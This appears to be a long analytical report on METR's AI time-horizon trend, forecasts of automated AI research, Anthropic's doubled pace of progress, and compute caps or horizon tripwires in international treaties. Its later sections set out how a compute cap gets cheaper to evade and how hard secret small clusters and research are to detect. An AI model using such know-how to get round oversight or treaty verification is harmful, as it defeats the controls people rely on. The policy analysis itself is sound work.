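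On the other hand, the similar trends for messy and tidy tasks in 2025 and the rise in METR's ratings for evaluation design suggest that progress on hard-to-score work is real. Neither measures the speed of that progress well. The trend comparison predates most of the acceleration, and the ratings' move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The present evidence therefore supports a large gap but is too thin to tell whether it is growing.

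The gap might close quickly if language models could judge messy or subjective work well enough. METR noted in 2025 that developers could then use those judgments as a training signal where no program can supply one. The philosophy task measures this kind of skill by asking models to judge the quality of an argument, and so far they do it less well than people.

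## How much warning the trend gives

If the best horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left before it reaches a target is

d · log₂(H/h)

where d is the doubling time, h is the best horizon today and H is the target. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. That gives about 20 months of warning if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 40 if each takes 7.

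Errors in the horizon change the forecast date fairly little because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm. If the human task times are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about 4 months at the faster pace or 8 at the slower one. A change of pace matters about as much. For example, if doublings began to take half as long midway to the target, the 20 months would shrink to 15.

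### Which horizon to wait for

The target horizon is the weakest input to an estimate of how much warning the trend gives. The most important target for early warning is the horizon at which agents could automate AI research, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to respond. Few forecasters have specified that horizon.

The lowest candidate is 80 hours. In March 2026, Cotra considered whether that might be enough, reasoning that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can build the parts of a month-long software project at the same time. If all long projects are like this, agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others and assigning them work.

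Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The target would then be the time needed to plan the division, about 320 hours.

Other candidate targets are higher. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, describes agents that match human researchers as able to do challenging research projects lasting months. The highest target is one year, the end of Ngo's scale. The table shows how much warning each target would give, counting from a 40-hour time horizon and taking "months" to mean three months.

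| Target horizon | Doublings | Warning at 3.6 months per doubling | Warning at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 320 hours | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 480 hours (three working months) | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

At the faster pace, the choice of target changes the length of the warning by almost 17 months, about four times as much as a 2.3-fold error in the human completion times would.

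Most forecasters give dates instead of horizons. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found it plausible that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. A simple model that METR's Thomas Kwa built in February 2026 predicts 99% automation around 2032, according to METR's list of research *Notes*.

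If T is the time until one of these dates, the trend would by then have reached a horizon of

h · 2^(T/d)

| Forecast | Horizon by then, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon by then, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, end of 2027 | about 500 hours | about 150 hours |
| Clark, end of 2028 | about 5,000 hours | about 500 hours |
| Kwa, mid-2032 | about 17 million hours | about 31,000 hours |

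None of the three proposed these horizons as requirements. But someone who accepts Kwa's date has to expect either that growth will slow from the 3.6-month pace or that automating research requires something that a working-year software horizon doesn't provide.

The *AI 2027* scenario accounts for the second possibility by separating two milestones. A reader's summary on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes them as AI that fully automates research engineering, followed by AI that automates all of AI research. People without AI help might need about five years to go from the first to the second. A time horizon on software tasks gives information about the first milestone but little about how far away the second is.

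AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives its final milestone a central date of April 2028 and a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 it added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Full automation may also come too late to be the event to watch for. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it, and asked the company to report measures that give earlier notice. If a large speed-up is the event that matters, the target horizon could be well below a month, and the best models may already have passed it.

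### How forecasts have fared

Cotra's two forecasts for 2026 missed in opposite directions. In January, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November, the best measured horizon was about 40 hours. The January forecast was too low by about 0.7 of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the latest pace. With a few weeks of the year left, the March guess looks too high by at least 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months.

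The second error is a reason not to react strongly to one new model. Cotra knew that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, but was impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. She also expected METR to struggle through the end of the year to create tasks hard enough to measure the best agents, so the published 40 hours may be an underestimate. If 80 hours is enough, errors of three to five months are about as large as the whole warning time, though they are small for a forecast that spans years.

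METR's early extrapolation was cautious. In a 2025 summary reproduced by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, METR predicted that in under a decade agents would be able to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Twenty months after METR introduced the time-horizon measure, the best agent could do about half of the week-long tasks of the kind METR uses.

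*AI 2027* overestimated how fast test results would improve in 2025, but it may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. The 80% horizon fell far short of the scenario. A commenter in the thread started by tdo noted that the scenario also had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August. The best score was about 75%. Yet in November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

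People who follow the trend closely also underestimated that effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### The assessment at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

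Most of the METR team agreed that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that factors of 1.3 and 3 were also plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it is.

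When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The doubled pace comes from one company's models and may not hold for the whole industry.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI's contribution would now be only about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

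Anthropic redacted the evidence a forecaster would most want to see. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, and Mowshowitz notes that they include its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic wanted to withhold details that might help its competitors move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Its conclusion that no clear bottleneck would stop further acceleration is therefore important but almost impossible to check.

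### From faster progress to faster researchers

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimated the size of this effect in two steps. The first separates better methods from larger amounts of training compute. Suppose better methods used to provide a share s of all progress, and only that part has sped up, by a factor x. Overall progress is then faster by a factor of

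s · x + (1 − s)

If this equals 2, x is 1 + 1/s, so Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 for x corresponds to a share s between two thirds and one half.

Cotra's second step accounts for researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, the speed of finding better methods grows only with the square root of labour. Making that search x times faster therefore requires labour to speed up by a factor of x². Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra widened the range for x to between 2 and 3, which puts x² between 4 and 9. She raised the final figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

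This result depends heavily on the factor of 2. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, the same two steps give only 2.6 to 3.2 for labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra noted that her estimate was close to what Anthropic's staff had reported. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, which is fair given how badly developers judged their own speed in its 2025 trial. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, and said that anyone who believed in one should expect powerful AI radically sooner.

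### Whether the horizon moved first

At Anthropic, task horizons mostly grew alongside the acceleration in research. Growing horizons gave people a general reason to expect agents to take over more research work, which they did. But nobody had established how long a horizon would have to be for research to go twice as fast, so people could not use the trend to predict when that would happen.

The measure was also unreliable at the critical time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The trend implies that the best horizon in mid-July was about 30 hours, well beyond what TH1.1 could measure reliably. The new task suite, TH2, appeared two weeks after METR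 published its finding that the pace had doubled.

Horizons also closely track other measures of present ability, so they are less likely to rise before those measures do. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used general benchmark scores to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had measured it. For 14 recent models, those scores explained nearly 98% of the variation in horizons. METR could not test the prediction closely because its task suite was reliable only up to 16 hours.

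Records of how people worked inside Anthropic gave somewhat better warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before AI tools, though it cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On 8 July Kwa argued from a similar figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as fast. This claim concerned individual researchers rather than overall progress, but it came four months before METR's assessment.

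Anthropic's own estimates were also close to a twofold speedup. In its August risk report, the company stated that AI made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

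Forecasters now have one case that links time horizons to the speed of research. If research at a leading company goes twice as fast when the best horizon is between 30 and 40 hours, they can ask what happens at 160 hours. But one case can't determine how research speed changes with the horizon, especially when the horizons are those of public models and the company was using stronger ones.

The acceleration also came well before full automation. In September METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR's later assessment of an early version of the same model found that people at Anthropic were still doing research with AI's help, though there were early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. A forecaster who waited for a horizon long enough for full automation would have missed a doubling in the pace of progress.

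### Measuring the speed-up directly

Evaluators could instead measure how much AI helps researchers. The obvious method, comparing people who use AI with people who don't, has become hard to use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Developers also kept some tasks out of the study, which biases the result in the same direction. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

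A newer pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). METR randomly assigned each of them Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

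This speed-up comes from replacing one model with another, so the total benefit of AI is larger if Opus 4.6 already helped. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, but only if the task stayed suitable. A script can get only so fast, and a later model might reach that limit within minutes.

The pilot is more relevant to early warning than a time horizon is, because it includes people and measures research output. But it covers one task with a clear numerical goal, so it leaves out the choice of what to research. And a speed-up of 1.8 on one task doesn't make a whole company 1.8 times as fast, since researchers also wait for training runs and spend time on experiments that fail. The pilot measures a speed-up that has already happened, so it could give early warning of faster AI progress only if individual researchers speed up before the company as a whole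 does.

### Delays that use up the warning

The warning time in the formula starts when a model reaches a given horizon, but outsiders learn about it later because companies use their best models internally before release and METR publishes horizons only for public models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

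METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. The runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious results. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview.

Such short evaluations may miss a change of pace. In the system card for that model, Anthropic said that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends and that METR's tests were consistent with this. Two months later, after studying the company's internal data over a longer period, METR reported the doubled pace. Both statements can be true, because a model can be in line with a trend that has already accelerated, but an outsider who read only the first would not have known about the acceleration.

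Publication adds further delay. METR published its 23 September observations about Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon grows by about a third in that time. When the observations appeared, METR was already directing readers to its newer assessment for a broader view.

The longest delay was for the threshold itself. If Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July, the public learned of this from METR almost four months later, on 5 November, a delay slightly longer than one doubling time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower AI progress on 12 September, but others could not check his appeal as they could a measurement.

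Subtracting a four-month delay from the earlier figures leaves about 16 months of warning for a one-year target and about 7 months for a 320-hour target. It leaves none for an 80-hour target, because at the latest pace models would reach 80 hours before anyone outside the company knew how close they were. Governments and companies would still need time to agree on a response and carry it out.

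## What a limit on training compute would do to horizons

States can count chips and arithmetic operations more easily than they can measure what an AI system can do, so proposals for international agreements often limit training compute instead of capability. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI consortium, uses compute as a proxy for capability, but notes that more efficient algorithms would require adjustments. To set such a limit, or to know when to lower it, states need to estimate what models trained under it can do. The relation between compute and time horizons gives them a rough estimate.

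### How horizons grow with training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this relation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. To separate the effect of compute from that of the better methods used in newer models, they compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

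They found that

h ∝ (A · C)^0.454

where h is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The product A · C is called effective compute. Ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. That is far less than the 90-fold increase that Fogelson and colleagues derived for halving errors. The 4.6 comes from horizons themselves, whereas the 90 comes from how well models predict text, so the 4.6 is probably the better guide.

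A single slope fitted both model families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the evidence comes from only two families of fairly weak models, and the trend flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels, so extra compute may help less at larger scales.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues also used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. That compute grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the horizons of OpenAI's models. Their forecast assumes that the two growth rates stay proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too.

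The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections for future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish as the flattening suggests, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

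No slowdown has come yet. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. If each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as many operations every year, compute is growing roughly four- to fivefold a year at the two companies. Horizons are growing about tenfold a year at METR's latest pace. The comparison is rough because the spending figures include the cost of serving users, but horizons seem to have grown faster than compute since the forecast.

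### Whether better methods need more compute

The forecast delays are long because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a compute slowdown also slows the search for better methods. The forecast treats computing power for experiments as the only thing that limits that search:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which methods improve, and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ sets how much experiments help, and a positive β makes each further percentage gain in A harder to find. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. If E stops growing, the growth rate of A falls toward zero.

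This equation has no term for researchers, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research find better methods ever faster without more computing power. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, the forecast hardly changed. Halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

AI that does research could change the doubling time much more. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for OpenAI, the horizon would double about every five years if all compute stayed fixed and research labour grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI instead made research labour grow tenfold a year, the horizon would double about every 12 months, with compute still fixed.

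In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI labour already makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will arrive in 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more computing power. Allowing for that cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

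labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

where compute means research compute. Tenfold labour with fixed compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and halving compute with fixed labour slows it by 27%. On this formula a limit on research compute would slow progress without stopping it.

The history of individual innovations suggests that such a limit would have to be very strict. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more operations than training GPT-2 took, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original work on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, used one machine with eight older chips.

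Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later large-scale tests. He also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The number of operations used to develop a typical compute-intensive innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed limit would hinder research more over time.

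Many methods also help only when training runs are large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that methods became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 depended on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would have been available to someone who stayed at a small scale throughout. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A cap near today's largest runs would leave most such gains available, while a very low cap would remove many of them.

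### How horizons rise under a fixed cap

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score and uses three families of Llama models to measure how the score rises with compute alone. It attributes the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods.

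The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the results differ between the three families. Earlier work found about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold a year for models that reach a level others have already reached. Catching up may be easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods and train on a stronger model's output.

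Anthropic's recent models support the view that compute is a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, an equally good model would now need about 10^26.

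An example shows how much a horizon could rise under a cap. Suppose that:

- The cap equals the compute used for a model with a 40-hour horizon, and every developer obeys it.
- The horizon is proportional to effective compute to the power 0.454, even for tasks longer than anyone has tested.
- Methods become six times as efficient every year.
- Agents get the same computing budget for each task as they do now.

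After t years, the horizon in hours is

40 · 6^(0.454t)

It doubles about every 10 months. This assumes that developers can spend as much as they like on experiments. If the agreement also freezes experimental compute, extra researchers make no difference and β is 1, the efficiency of methods rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The horizon is then

40 · (1 + t · ln 6)^0.454

| Time after the cap starts | Only training runs capped | Experiments also capped |
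|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 460 hours | 93 hours |
| 5 years | 2,300 hours | 114 hours |

A cap on training runs alone therefore lets the horizon pass a working year in under five years, whereas a cap on all research compute keeps it below a working month. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose the broader kind of limit, covering all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Officials would have to decide which experiments count toward the limit, and Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

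The results in the middle column depend heavily on the sixfold figure. With threefold progress, the horizon doubles every 17 months, and with 60-fold progress, every 4.5 months. If Ho and colleagues' own conversion from capability to horizons replaces the power of 0.454, sixfold progress doubles the horizon every 7 to 8 months.

Sixfold may be too low for recent models. With a power of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, methods would have to become more than 30 times as efficient each year. Either methods have recently improved much faster than Ho and colleagues estimated, or newer models' horizons are growing in ways that the Llama and Qwen data don't capture.

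Reinforcement learning is a likely source of horizon growth that doesn't come from better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After pretraining, the three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If 5 points on that version also correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon grew about fourfold with almost no improvement in pretraining. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

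Lowering the cap tenfold would shorten the 40-hour horizon to about 14 hours, but sixfold yearly progress would make up the difference in about 15 months. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models.

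Evading a cap also gets cheaper over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that hardware improves alongside methods, so inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. If each year methods become six times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost eightfold a year. A secret project that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million after one year and under $2 million after two.

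### Computing power spent after training

A cap on training compute doesn't cover the compute an agent uses while it works on a task. The example above assumed that amount stayed fixed, but developers who can't train larger models would have a strong reason to increase it.

In AISI's cyber tests, using 20 times as many tokens made the best 80% horizon seven times as long. If horizons on those tasks grew with training compute to the power of 0.454, getting the same increase from training would take about 70 times the compute. The comparison mixes two kinds of task and two success rates, so it gives only a rough idea of how much improvement a limit on training compute would fail to cover.

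Work cited by Fogelson and colleagues also found sharply diminishing returns to run-time compute on METR's horizons, which fits METR's own test with Claude Opus 4.5. Run-time compute is therefore more likely to produce one large increase in the horizon than to keep it growing for years.

For tasks with a reliable checker, Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the share an AI solves in at least one of k attempts:

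ln(share solved) ≈ a · k^b

where a and b are negative. Suppose one attempt succeeds on 10% of tasks of some length, and b is −0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. With 100 attempts the share rises to 56%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, tasks with a 10% success rate are about 39 times as long as the agent's horizon. With 100 attempts and a reliable checker, such an agent could therefore solve about half of the tasks 39 times longer than its horizon. The real gain would often be smaller, because agents tend to fail the same task repeatedly, and most long projects have no such checker.

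Run-time compute can also weaken the cap indirectly, because companies can use it to run agents that do AI research. If those agents find more efficient methods, the next model trained under the same cap will have a longer horizon. To prevent this, a state would have to limit the computing power companies use to run their models on AI research, as well as the computing power they use for training.

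## Using the horizon as a tripwire in a treaty

Better methods can raise capability under any fixed limit on training compute, so states might prefer to limit capability itself. They could agree on a time horizon, such as 40 hours, and on what each state must do once one of its models reaches that horizon.

### Limits and thresholds that already exist

No published treaty proposal appears to use a time horizon as a tripwire. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, and the other four focus on verification and leave the limit open. The limits that are set range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If time horizons are proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.454, then with the same methods, the loosest limit allows a horizon about 23 times as long as the strictest.

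The strictest limit is in MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues would rather limit the trained system's capabilities, but they limit operations because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

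Capability tests have two supporting roles in the draft treaty. If monitoring of a training run reveals worrying capabilities, a technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. It can also test finished models to find out whether the compute limits need to change. No particular score triggers either step. Scher and colleagues cite METR's 2025 paper only as evidence that AI is getting better at pursuing goals.

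In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also prefer compute as the main trigger for a pause. They argue that tests can't detect dangers nobody has thought to test for, but are useful for adjusting a compute limit over time.

AI companies have gone further with capability thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes tripwire capabilities as ones that could pose catastrophic risks and so call for strong, possibly costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and all three have since set thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Anthropic's depends on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's has two levels, "High" and "Critical". None of these thresholds is a time horizon. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closest, with a checkpoint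 that signaled the need to prepare, rather than stop, once models could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

A company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it can rewrite the rules. OpenAI began to revise its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. It responded by strengthening the safeguards for releasing the model.

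Some people in the industry now want shared limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, the company's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither proposal depends on a particular measure of capability, so a time horizon could serve as one. The United States and China were discussing AI at the highest level in late 2026, but had not agreed on any limit to its development.

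### Choosing the limit

Negotiators would have to start from the ability they want to prevent and work backwards. Suppose they want to prevent AI that can automate AI research, and believe that this requires a horizon of H hours. The limit must be lower than H, because a measurement can be too low and because models improve between tests. A suitable limit is

H/(k · 2^(m/d))

where k is the largest factor by which a measurement is likely to understate the horizon, m is the number of months that can pass between one test and an effective halt, and d is the doubling time.

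The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. If tests take place every three months, each takes two weeks, and halting development takes another month, m is 4.5. The table shows the resulting limits for three estimates of the horizon needed to automate AI research.

| Horizon to prevent | Limit if horizons double every 3.6 months | Limit if they double every 7 months |
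|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| 320 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 240 hours | 370 hours |

A limit of 40 hours is therefore reasonable if the dangerous horizon is about 320 hours. But GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about 40 hours, so the treaty would stop development on its first day. As a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Models are harder to scrap than warships, however, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it.

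The trigger could also come too late, since Anthropic's pace of progress had already doubled when the best measured horizons were between 30 and 40 hours. If faster research is itself the danger, a 40-hour limit gives no warning. The best fix is to lower the limit or add a trigger that measures the speed of research directly. Testing more often would help only a little, because most of the safety margin comes from measurement error. If the danger begins at a 320-hour horizon, testing monthly instead of quarterly would allow a limit of 56 hours instead of 38.

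Errors in the human task times matter less for a treaty if negotiators base the limit on what models with a given measured horizon can do. If they choose 40 hours this way, the same errors affect both the limit and the measured horizon of any model compared with it. This doesn't hold if they choose the limit by reasoning about how long real research projects take, because the errors then affect only the measured horizon.

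### Which models to test, and when

Companies use their best models internally before release, so testing only public models would miss the ones that matter most for automated research. A treaty should require a test before a company's own staff can use a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already separates research, internal use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A treaty could add a horizon test to the review before internal use.

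By that time the model exists, and somebody could steal or misuse it. Testing unfinished models reduces this risk. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. Under MIRI's draft, developers must provide these to the technical body on request. If inspectors test a checkpoint every time the training compute doubles, the horizon should grow by only about 37% between tests, given the same power of 0.454.

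Reinforcement learning makes this schedule less reliable because it can lengthen horizons quickly with relatively little compute. Reinforcement learning runs would need their own tests at fixed intervals. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing reinforcement learning on any leading model. That documentation could include a recent horizon measurement.

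A time horizon is hard to measure during pretraining because the model can't yet work well as an agent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss can be measured from the start of training, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, so loss and time horizons suit different stages of training.

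Tests can't reveal a model that its owner hides, so states would have to track AI chips to detect secret training. MIRI's draft requires them to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

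Secret research is harder to detect than secret training, because it can require very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if states control only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. A horizon limit needs nearly all the same verification measures as a compute limit, so states would still have to count chips.

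### Who holds the secret tasks

The tasks have to stay secret, but rival states also have to trust them. If an American organization wrote and held all the tasks, China could suspect it of choosing ones that made Chinese models look dangerous. If both governments held copies, either could pass them to its own developers.

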